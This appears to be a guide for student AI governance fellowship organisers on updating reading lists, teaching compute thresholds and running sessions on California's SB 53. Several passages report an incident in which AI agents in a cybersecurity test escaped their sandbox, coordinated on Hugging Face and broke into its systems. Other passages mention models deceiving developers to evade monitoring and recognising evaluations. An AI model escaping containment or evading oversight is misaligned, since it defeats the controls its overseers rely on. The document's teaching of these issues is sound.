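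| Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | – | 20 min | 20 min | – |
| Ngo and colleagues, on the alignment problem | – | – | – | no time given |
| International scientific report, 2024 | – | – | 24 pages | no pages given |

AISST's older list and Berkeley's have the same four items in week one, three of which are also in BlueDot's first week. In week two, Berkeley kept the readings by Hendrycks and Chan, dropped Cotra's essay, and added a paper by Ngo and colleagues and the international report. The reading times and page ranges also match, including an instruction to start one passage at the bottom of page 8. These matches are stronger evidence of a connection than the shared titles, because the texts are well known in the field.

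Berkeley also copied the older version. By summer 2025 AISST had dropped Ngo's essay from week one, cut Buchanan's paper to its executive summary and added the long report by Sevilla and colleagues on whether AI training can keep growing. Berkeley's list that autumn had none of these changes. This may be because the older page invites people to apply for "this spring" without giving a year, so an organiser who found it through a search could easily have mistaken it for the current one.

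Other groups have borrowed more loosely. NAISI at Nottingham tells its members that the governance sessions will draw on BlueDot's course and other resources. Two of the autumn 2025 session titles from BAIST at Brown, on risks from advanced AI and on safety standards, are identical to AISST's. A third, on the "AI policy toolkit", is the title of a unit in BlueDot's 2024–25 course. These matches suggest that Brown's organisers consulted both syllabi, though the readings may differ.

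### What borrowing saves and what it costs

Borrowing a reading list mainly saves time. UBC's facilitators, for example, spent hours planning each policy session from scratch. A borrowed list also includes decisions that are tedious to make well, such as which parts of a long paper a newcomer can skip. For the third week of its older list, AISST picked 30 pages of a paper by Anderljung and colleagues on regulating frontier AI, allowed 55 minutes for them, and told facilitators to stop for discussion after the second section. An organiser who had never taught the paper would probably have assigned all of it, or only the abstract.

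A group that copies a reading list also copies its gaps. In the first week of the older list, Ngo's essay and Henshall's charts both present AI progress as fast and likely to continue, and no core reading explains why it might slow down. Berkeley's fellows read this version. AISST partly filled the gap by adding Sevilla and colleagues, who examine whether shortages of chips, electricity or data could hold back training.

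Adding to a borrowed list can also spoil the part that worked. Berkeley's three inherited extracts in week two take 32 minutes. Its two additions have no page ranges or time estimates, even though AISST assigned only 24 selected pages from the same international report and still had an overfull evening. The only two 2025 publications in Berkeley's first three meetings are in week 0, for which BASIS tells participants no reading is required, so the most recent material is the easiest to skip.

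### How readings go out of date

The most obvious problems arise when laws change. In its older list, AISST set aside 15 minutes for section 4 of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. That was sensible in spring 2024, when the order was central to American federal policy on frontier models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. For summer 2025, AISST removed the order itself from week three but assigned a 2023 explainer, *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, without noting that the order had been revoked.

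A good facilitator would have mentioned the revocation, and a revoked order can reasonably be taught as history, since fellows can ask what it achieved and why it was so easy to undo. But a facilitator who relied on the list would have spent part of the evening on duties that no longer existed, and anyone who copies the older list today copies the order too. Federal policy has since moved on to other documents. An organiser could consider using the same slot for a recent executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* welcomes.

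Forecasts age quickly too. *Governance Course*, apparently written in early 2025, contains a participant's notes on each reading from AISST's first week. AISST used the same four readings again that summer, so this was the refreshed list. The participant still found the sources "a bit outdated", even though the report by Sevilla and colleagues dated only from 2024, because OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had changed the state of AI since the texts came out.

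This verdict comes from one reader, who had already taken MIT's alignment course and a graduate class in deep learning. They gave up the diary after a week because writing it took too long. A law student might not have noticed that any of the readings were old. The notes on individual readings are more useful than the overall verdict. The participant learned most from the forecast by Sevilla and colleagues, which covered chip manufacturing, a subject mostly new to them. Their main objection was that it left out synthetic data (training material that AI models generate). They skimmed Buchanan's 2020 paper but thought it named some useful policy levers. They skipped the 2017 video on neural networks because they had seen it several times, but called it an excellent explainer.

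Readings go out of date at different rates, so the year of publication is a poor guide to whether one is still useful. An explanation of how a neural network learns can last a decade, and an argument about liability may stay relevant after several of the bills it discusses are no longer current. A chart of model performance can be misleading within a year, and a description of a law can be outdated as soon as the law changes. An organiser with one free afternoon before term should spend it updating the readings on laws and forecasts rather than the explainers.

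### Changing the questions

Replacing old texts one by one doesn't help if the question they answer is no longer interesting. AISST changed its questions, and listed four on its spring 2025 page. Two were general questions about how much AI progress to expect over the next few years and what risks come from misuse and misalignment. The other two were about how regulators can audit frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and how new hardware mechanisms could stop malicious or irresponsible actors from creating powerful models.

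For spring 2026, AISST kept the two general questions and replaced the others with five. One compares "theories of victory", accounts of how the world could get through the development of advanced AI safely, such as a pause, American dominance, or cooperative international development. The other four cover liability and private governance, China, computing power and export controls, and early measures such as mandatory disclosure.

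The earlier questions on audits and hardware gave the group a goal and required it to find a tool. For the newer ones, the group has to consider what the goal should be, or whether a tool that governments already use has worked, so it needs different readings. A single proposal can be enough for a question about future hardware, but to judge how effective export controls have been, a group needs evidence from after they took effect, and probably two writers who interpret that evidence differently.

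These pages describe what organizers intend to cover, and fellows may well have argued about China in 2025 too. Programs also copy each other's pages. For spring 2026, CAIAC at Columbia advertised its fellowship with AISST's earlier four questions, word for word, after Harvard had replaced them. Applicants see Columbia's description before its readings, which may be newer.

### BlueDot's 2026 redesign

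BlueDot Impact went further and replaced its whole course. *AI Governance (2024-2025)* had eight units in a familiar order, starting with how AI systems work, then covering the policy toolkit and existing rules, and ending with proposals and ways to contribute. The 2026 course, *Frontier AI Governance*, has six units, and none of them covers how AI works.

The first unit teaches participants to check claims about AI. In BlueDot Impact's *Independent Evaluations*, they compare three frontier models on several benchmarks, see how the rankings shift, and consider how they would explain a combined score to a policymaker in 30 seconds. BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card* then covers a real failure, in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test in June and July 2026 escaped their closed environment and coordinated with each other on Hugging Face, a website for sharing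 AI models. Participants read an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then parts of OpenAI's system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) for GPT-6 Astra. BlueDot asks them to read the card as if they had to brief someone important the next day, and to notice where it is vague and what a careful reader would find missing.

The second unit covers the institutions that could respond. BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* opens with an article by Arnold and Llerena, who find it "unclear" whether any law required someone to report the Hugging Face incident. Participants then map who has the legal authority to act and who has the staff, access and technical skill, on the assumption that most institutions have either the authority or the capacity but not both.

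In unit three, participants compare strategies. The main reading in BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* is from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It sorts nine strategies by how much control governments or companies have and how concentrated that control is, and rates each for feasibility and for the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power. In BlueDot Impact's *Face off*, participants choose between an international moratorium on frontier development and continued progress under verified safety conditions. Both descriptions come from a team that prefers continued progress, so BlueDot adds a treaty summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the moratorium. Participants may reject both plans if they name a premise the two share and explain what follows from rejecting it.

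In unit four, participants stress-test the strategy they found most convincing. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* cover what might happen if AI greatly accelerated AI research, including the possibility that people and computing power would remain bottlenecks. For BlueDot Impact's *Exercise*, each participant identifies the first point at which their strategy would fail in such a world, redesigns it, and writes a one-page brief on the redesign's trade-offs.

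In unit five, participants take a position on a contested question. An outline on BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* page in August 2026 listed five questions and marked three as unfinished: how much control governments should have over highly capable AI, what the prospects are for international governance, and how to handle capabilities with both civilian and catastrophic uses. The other two were complete. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* is about models that anyone can download. Participants write a page on where they stand, what would change their minds, and whether their answer fits the strategy they chose in unit three.

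BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed* is the best model for a student syllabus. It starts with four kinds of document: a public appeal signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, a company's conditional promise, another company's account of how it paced its own work, and MIRI's draft treaty. Participants must specify what a slowdown would restrict, who would decide, on what evidence, and what would allow work to restart. They then answer the strongest objection from Nick Bostrom or Nora Belrose, who warn about the costs of delay and the ways a pause could backfire.

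BlueDot Impact's last unit, *Unit 6*, has almost no reading. Participants write down what they now believe, what needs doing and what they could do themselves. They choose an action for the next 30 days and a plan for six months, and ask their group for the strongest argument against the plan.

The 2023 list also had a reading on slowing down, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, but no core item that week replied to it. The participant's copy has no written tasks for the eight core weeks, though BlueDot may have set some elsewhere. A fellow could complete that list just by understanding each text. In 2026, participants have to commit to a choice in unit three, see it fail in unit four and defend a position in unit five, which is harder to do by repeating what they have read.

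None of the 40 core items from 2023 appears, even as optional reading, in the 2026 lists on institutions, strategic visions, the intelligence explosion, open weights or slowing development. A group using a list derived from the 2023 one is teaching from texts that BlueDot has largely dropped.

Copying the whole new course wouldn't work, however. The readings on slowing development alone take two hours, and those in unit four take three hours and 40 minutes, while a student cohort has about 45 minutes. BlueDot also expects some familiarity with AI that first-time fellows may lack. Its notes also contain opinions, such as the contestable claim in unit four that the threat of mutual sabotage between states already roughly describes the strategic situation. An organiser who pastes in the notes will pass that claim on as background. It makes more sense to borrow the form of the questions, along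 with one or two readings for each.

### A procedure for updating the list

The first step is to write down one question for each meeting before looking at any readings. A good question has at least two answers that an informed person could defend. For example, a group could spend a whole meeting discussing "Have export controls on chips done what they were meant to do?", whereas a facilitator could give the one answer to "What is compute governance?" in five minutes.

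Each question then needs one primary document and one objection. The primary document is the text people are arguing about, such as a law, a company's safety policy, a draft treaty or an investigation report. Summaries are quicker to read, but fellows who have read only a summary can't check whether it is fair. The objection should come from someone who believes it, for the same reason that BlueDot added MIRI's treaty summary. A third, short reading can describe a case. Anything else belongs in the optional list.

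The organiser should then time how long each extract takes to read at an ordinary pace. It is better to give the extracts to a friend from outside the field, because people who already know an argument read it too fast. If the total is more than 45 minutes, the organiser should shorten the extracts and keep the objection, because dropping it, though tempting, makes the list one-sided.

About a week before each meeting, the facilitator should check the legal status of every law, order and bill in the readings, including whether it is in force and whether it has been amended, blocked in court or replaced. The legal code is a better source for this than a news article or the original bill. METR's reference guide to frontier AI laws gives section numbers, such as 22757.10 to 22757.16 of California's Business and Professions Code for the main part of SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. If the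 law has changed, the facilitator can replace the reading or keep it under a label such as "revoked January 2025, read as history".

Stanford's course on AI governance reserves the right to change its readings until two weeks before each lecture. A student group that reads during the meeting can make changes even later, until it prints the readings, because nobody has started them at home.

Organisers can update a reading list with a few small changes. Between March and December 2026, BlueDot Impact changed only one of the six core readings in its *Unit 2*. The article about reporting the Hugging Face incident replaced an essay on the state of AI policy, which moved to the optional list. Over the same months, BlueDot put a new strategy paper, *Radical Optionality*, first among the three readings in *Unit 3* and made a shorter introduction optional. In *Unit 4*, it swapped a core essay by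 Michael Nielsen for an optional one. A student organiser can realistically make one change to each meeting's readings every term.

Some groups prefer to choose new readings rather than reuse an existing list. Northwestern's AI Safety & Governance group mostly does this. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club* picks a paper or proposal each week and opens with a short summary for people who haven't finished it. This keeps a programme current but takes preparation time that a borrowed list would save. A compromise is to set the list at the start of term but leave one late meeting open for developments since then.

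Finally, the top of the syllabus should give the term and year, the version of any list it came from, and the date someone last checked the laws. Toronto's technical fellowship provides half of this. TAISI's *Alignment Fellowship F25* has the season and year in its title, and the organisers call their curriculum "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. Old versions should link to the new one. The 2021 announcement was updated with such a link, and its outdated details were deleted, after a reader complained of finding the full curriculum only through a link within a link in a footnote.

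### One week, with minutes

Suppose a group is discussing whether an AI company should have to tell the government when one of its models breaks into someone else's systems. The case is the Hugging Face incident, and the primary document is the part of SB 53 on reporting safety incidents, with the definitions it depends on. Arnold and Llerena's article helps fellows apply reporting laws to the case. For the objection, the group can read the opening of Dean Ball's proposal for private governance, which BlueDot lists as optional. Under his proposal, certified private bodies would regulate frontier developers, which challenges the assumption that a state agency should supervise them.

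| Minutes | Activity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Food, the question, and a first show of hands | 10 |
| 10–18 | Read the main findings of METR's investigation | 8 |
| 18–30 | Discuss what happened and who needed to know | 12 |
| 30–42 | Read SB 53's definitions and reporting duty | 12 |
| 42–52 | Read an extract from Arnold and Llerena | 10 |
| 52–80 | In pairs, then together: would SB 53 have required a report? | 28 |
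| 80–90 | Read the opening of Ball's proposal | 10 |
| 90–112 | Discuss who should receive reports and what they could do with them | 22 |
| 112–120 | Second show of hands, and one sentence each on what would change their minds | 8 |

That makes 40 minutes of reading and 62 of discussion. The organiser should cut each extract to fit its reading time. The statute will probably need the most cutting, since legal definitions are slow to read for anyone who hasn't read a law before. A week ahead, the facilitator would check that California hasn't amended the reporting duty and that no federal law has overridden it. The second check matters because OpenAI and others are asking the government for a federal framework.

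If the first discussion, about what happened, runs over, the facilitator can summarise Arnold and Llerena in two minutes, which saves eight minutes. Ball's objection should stay, because by then most participants will probably have agreed that companies ought to report.

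## Deciding how much machine learning to teach

California's reporting duty in that example applies only to developers of "frontier models", which the statute defines by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A fellow who doesn't know what training is can't tell which companies the definition covers. A governance track therefore has to teach some machine learning (building AI systems by having them learn patterns from data), but organisers have chosen very different amounts.

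### What existing tracks teach

None of the student governance tracks described so far requires a technical background, so fellows have to learn what they need from the programme. Judging by the titles in the first week of AISST's older list, only the 12.5-minute video is mainly about how a network works. The rest of that week's 57 minutes covers the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, and the pace of progress. No title that week mentions fine-tuning, downloadable models or testing, although fellows spend 30 minutes of week four reading about evaluations for extreme risks.

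BlueDot devoted 100 of its 695 core minutes, about a seventh, to machine learning in 2023, according to *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. Its machine learning list shared three items with AISST's and also included a video on gradient descent (the procedure by which a network gradually reduces its errors), a short introduction to machine learning and an explanation of how ChatGPT works. AISST's shorter list has none of these extra items, so it omits most of the explanation of how models learn.

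The Brown AI Safety Team dropped its machine learning session for spring 2026. Fellows now reach audits in their third meeting and compute in their fourth without first learning the basics of machine learning, unless the opening "Foundations" meeting covers them.

Other groups move the basics outside the meetings. MAIA offers self-paced material on neural networks, transformers (the design behind current language models) and backpropagation (the calculation used to work out how to adjust a network). *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) has an optional "Week 0" with much longer readings than the other weeks, and students don't discuss these readings at the first meeting. Self-study saves meeting time, but the students who find the material hardest are probably the most likely to skip it, and the facilitator may not find out until the session on compute.

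The ILINA seminar, which an organisation runs rather than students, starts with much more basic material. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* devotes the first week to what a computer is, how it works and how to start coding. The second week covers AI and deep learning, and includes the same neural network video that AISST uses. Both weeks include a practical demonstration, and their five mandatory items are all videos. ILINA has time for this because it spends nine weeks on governance, followed by three on research skills.

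| Programme | Technical material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AISST, older list | Neural networks, the AI triad, pace of progress | About 57 minutes of reading |
| BlueDot, 2023 | Three of the same items, plus gradient descent, an introduction to machine learning and ChatGPT | 100 of 695 core minutes |
| Brown AI Safety Team, autumn 2025 | Introduction to machine learning | One meeting of eight |
| Brown AI Safety Team, spring 2026 | None listed | – |
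| MAIA, 2026 | Neural networks, transformers, backpropagation | Self-paced |
| ILINA | Computers and coding, then AI and deep learning | Two of nine governance weeks |

### What a policy student needs

A fellow can follow the later sessions with five ideas: the difference between training and use, scaling, fine-tuning, open weights, and what an evaluation can show. Fellows who lack one of these ideas tend to misread a policy question that depends on it.

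A company trains a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Those numbers normally stay fixed when someone later asks the model a question. Fellows who don't know this distinction will find it hard to discuss when a legal duty should begin. The European Commission (2025) expects developers to estimate their training compute before the main run starts, and they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. This timing makes little sense to someone who thinks a chatbot learns mainly by talking to its users.

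Scaling means that models tend to become more capable as developers increase parameters, training data and compute. It explains why governments measure compute or restrict chips. Fellows who haven't heard of scaling will see a limit on compute as arbitrary. If they learn only that more compute makes models more capable, they may assume that the model with the most compute is always the most dangerous.

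Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data, to change how it behaves. Policymakers have to decide who is responsible for the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned versions of the models it covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Someone who thinks fine-tuning means changing a few settings can't judge either rule, or ask whether a small modification might still make a model more dangerous.

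Parameters are also called weights, and a model has open weights if anyone can download them. The developer can't take back downloaded copies, so fellows need to understand open weights to judge what a regulator could achieve by ordering a recall. They also need to know that open weights alone don't make a model open source in law. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but the European Commission says that a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Its *General FAQ* adds that models classed as posing systemic risk don't get the exemption.

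It is easy to read too much into evaluation results. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails may still be capable of it. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. It may also have recognised the test, a problem that MAIA lists among its technical topics as "evaluation awareness". A fellow who misses this will think that a regulator can safely approve a release because the model failed to complete the dangerous tasks. Abungu devotes a week to audits and evaluations, with an optional reading by Gabriel Mukobi, the founder of Stanford's group, on reasons to doubt their impact.

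Backpropagation, programming and the inner design of transformers aren't on this list. They are worth knowing, but a fellow can discuss all of these rules without them.

### A worked example: does the law cover this model?

A short calculation brings several of these ideas together. It starts from a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word). The Commission accepts this approximation for some large models of this kind:

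C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a model has 405 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Meta did with its largest Llama 3 model:

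6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This model's training took 3.8 times that amount, which is 38 per cent of California's threshold of 10^26. The Commission allows developers' estimates an error margin of 30 per cent, but an error of that size wouldn't move the model across either threshold.

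Fellows can also start from a legal threshold and calculate how many training tokens it would take to reach it. With the same number of parameters, the model would reach California's threshold at about 41 trillion tokens. Under the one-third rule, another company would have to fine-tune it on roughly 5.2 trillion tokens before taking on a provider's duties. A law firm that fine-tuned it on ten million pages of court judgments, at 500 tokens a page, would use five billion tokens, about a thousandth of that amount. This shows why the Commission expects few companies to meet the test at present.

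The Commission's other method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of its examples assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it. At that rate, training the example model would take about 10,000 chips running for 90 days. The figure helps law students see why export controls on chips and thresholds on compute are so often discussed together.

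The first formula needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models such as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), in which parts of the network are split into smaller networks called experts and each token goes through only some of them. For these models, P should be roughly the number of parameters used for each token. If the 405-billion-parameter model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would be about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold as well. A fellow who used the total parameter count from a headline would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

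### The thresholds in force

Several of the legal numbers have changed or are about to, so they belong in the facilitator's check the week before.

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | The dense example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | In force | Above |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Below |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 | Below |
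| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 | Below |

The American laws use nearly the same definition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original version also required a model's compute to have cost more than $100 million, and covered models derived from a frontier model by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The amended law has neither provision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois uses the same compute threshold and places heavier obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York use that revenue figure too, so a fellow who has calculated a model's compute still has to check the developer's revenue.

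Europe's threshold is the most likely to be out of date when a cohort meets. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated" (Euronews, 2025).

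The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) noted in February. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

The category already has practical consequences. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026. Developers with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions.

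### Why compute is an imperfect measure

As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can cover too many models or too few. When chips improve and prices fall, more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, so the rule starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier, as Bertuzzi's tens of models illustrate. More efficient training methods can also let a model match last year's leaders while staying below the threshold. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but lets the Commission decide when that is.

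Distillation creates a further gap. A developer can train a large model, then use its outputs to train a smaller one that keeps much of its ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer doesn't have to include the compute used to train the large model in its estimate for the small one. But it must include the compute spent generating private training data, even data it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

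The compute a model uses to answer questions matters more each year. Many current models can work on a hard question for longer, trying several approaches before they reply, and they often do better. This doesn't add to their training compute. The AI Act's explanatory text refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", and California counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Two models with identical training compute can therefore perform very differently if one is given much longer to think, and neither the AI Act's threshold nor California's accounts for the difference.

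Legislators knew the measure was rough. In Europe, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most capable, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

Abungu's optional readings include a proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for "entity-based regulation", which would regulate companies rather than models. The proposal would work well as the objection in a session on thresholds. Fellows could ask whether a company-based rule would apply to a small firm with a very capable distilled model.

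### How much is enough

The case for more technical content is strongest for people who want to work in AI policy. They will have to talk to engineers, and a basic mistake about training or parameters can lead the engineers to dismiss them. Twelve minutes of video also won't prepare them to challenge the confident but false claims they will hear, such as that a trillion-parameter model must be above the EU threshold, or that a clean test result proves a model harmless.

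Some law schools require far more. *Artificial Intelligence Foundations Legal Practice* (Nguyen, 2025) requires University of Florida students to first take a short class, "Python for Machine Learning and AI", unless they can show they already know enough Python. But both are university classes, while a student fellowship has only sixteen hours.

The first argument for teaching less machine learning is the time it takes. Two weeks, following ILINA's model, would take up a quarter of an eight-week track. A technical opening could also drive away law and policy students, who may conclude in the first week that the fellowship is for engineers. That worry is reasonable, but the published syllabi don't show how many people leave for this reason. Fellows who already know the material, like the MIT student who skipped AISST's neural network video, also get little from a basic session.

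One meeting on the five ideas, with short reminders later, is sensible for most eight-week tracks. The reading could be the first 12.5 minutes of the neural network video, a page of definitions written by the facilitator, and California's definition of a frontier model. That leaves plenty of time for pairs to do the compute calculation with a phone calculator. Fine-tuning, open weights and evaluations need only five minutes each at the start of the meetings that use them. A track without a session on compute or evaluations can teach less.

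Brown's spring arrangement looks risky by comparison because it covers audits and compute so early. The self-paced version suits a campus like MIT, where most students can probably learn the basics on their own. Elsewhere it works better as optional material for fellows who want to know how backpropagation works.

The facilitator can check whether the teaching was enough by asking fellows to explain in their own words why a rule uses the measure it does. For a compute threshold, a good answer would say that regulators want to identify the most capable models early, and that compute gives them a rough indication before anyone has tested the model. It would also mention a case where the measure fails, such as distillation. "Because models above 10^25 are dangerous" is a poor answer, since nothing special happens at that number.

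Section 22757.14 of SB 53 lists criteria that are useful for marking these answers. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is a free copy of the statute.

The same question works for the one-third rule on fine-tuning and the $500 million revenue test, which fellows can't answer by repeating what they learned about compute. Two minutes of writing at the end of the meeting is enough. If most of the cohort can only restate the number, the facilitator should review the calculation before the session on compute policy, and drop one of that evening's readings to make room.

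## Teaching the main policy subjects

Five subjects recur in the published syllabi: rules for frontier developers, audits and evaluations, compute and export controls, liability, and international governance. An eight-week track has six policy evenings, so spending one on each subject leaves one free for a present-day subject such as copyright. Rules for frontier developers should come first, because discussions of the other subjects repeatedly use the definitions in those rules.

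### Rules for frontier developers

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known early case for these rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons why regulating frontier models is hard: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a regulator with power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Three American states have since adopted the reporting part, but none requires a company to get approval before training or releasing a model.

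GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces California's law in full. At 6,879 words it is too long for one meeting, but the law's tests follow a simple order. A developer first checks whether its training compute is above the 10^26 threshold. If its revenue is also above $500 million, it counts as a large developer and has more duties.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it then applies. The framework must also cover outside testing, the security of unreleased weights, and models used only internally. With each new model, the developer publishes a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report, with facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally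 every three months.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The model must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

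New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this. New York State Senate (2026) gives the text of the RAISE amendment as introduced in January. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
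|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
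| Disclosure statement from large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally set its limits at $10 million and $30 million. In California and New York, the main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face that fine.

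Critics can fairly say that these laws let companies write their own rules. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The new safeguards cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to others.

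The law's defenders reply that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate the missing evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safeguards and public bodies check the claims. The state can also fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. This is a good defence of starting with disclosure, but it depends on public bodies being able to check the claims, and Ziosi says California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

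Developers can't easily avoid the three laws by excluding a state, so Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. Their future is uncertain, however. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

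### A two-hour session on SB 53

Redrafting a clause suits this subject because fellows have to decide exactly what they want a company to do. The reporting threshold in California's SB 53 is a good clause to work on. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the state said the incident fell below that threshold. Scott Wiener, the law's author, thought the governor should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company now wanted a stronger law.

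Under this plan, fellows discuss whether California should change its definition of a critical safety incident. The plan could follow or replace the session on incident reporting described earlier.

| Minutes | Activity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Food, and a private guess: did OpenAI have to report? | 6 |
| 6–18 | Read the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, the reporting duty and the penalty clause | 12 |
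| 18–32 | In pairs, test the incident against each part of the definition | 14 |
| 32–39 | Read Pho's article | 7 |
| 39–50 | Discuss whether the high threshold was a mistake or a reasonable choice | 11 |
| 50–75 | In pairs, write a new definition in 60 words or fewer | 25 |
| 75–90 | Swap drafts and look for loopholes | 15 |
| 90–96 | Read the summary of *Trust but Verify* | 6 |
| 96–112 | Discuss who would read the extra reports and what they could do | 16 |
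| 112–120 | Vote on the drafts, with one sentence each on the main doubt | 8 |

Reading is limited to 25 minutes to leave time for drafting. In the first exercise, fellows should find that three of the four parts of the definition require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Fellows can reasonably disagree about whether a model's escape from a cybersecurity test meets those conditions, but they have to cite the words that support their view.

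A typical first draft might cover any case in which "a frontier model gains access to an outside computer system without the owner's permission". That would have covered the Hugging Face case, but it would also cover every criminal who used a chatbot to guess a password, so the state could receive thousands of reports about ordinary crime. Adding "and no user instructed it to do so" removes most of those cases but invites disputes about what the user meant.

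When the pairs swap drafts, one person should read as a company lawyer trying to avoid a report and the other as the official who has to sort them. The facilitator can give everyone the same four cases:

- An agent breaks into a supplier's server, and the repairs cost $200,000.
- Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody has used them yet.
- A model lies in a test designed to make it lie.
- A chatbot promises a customer the wrong refund.

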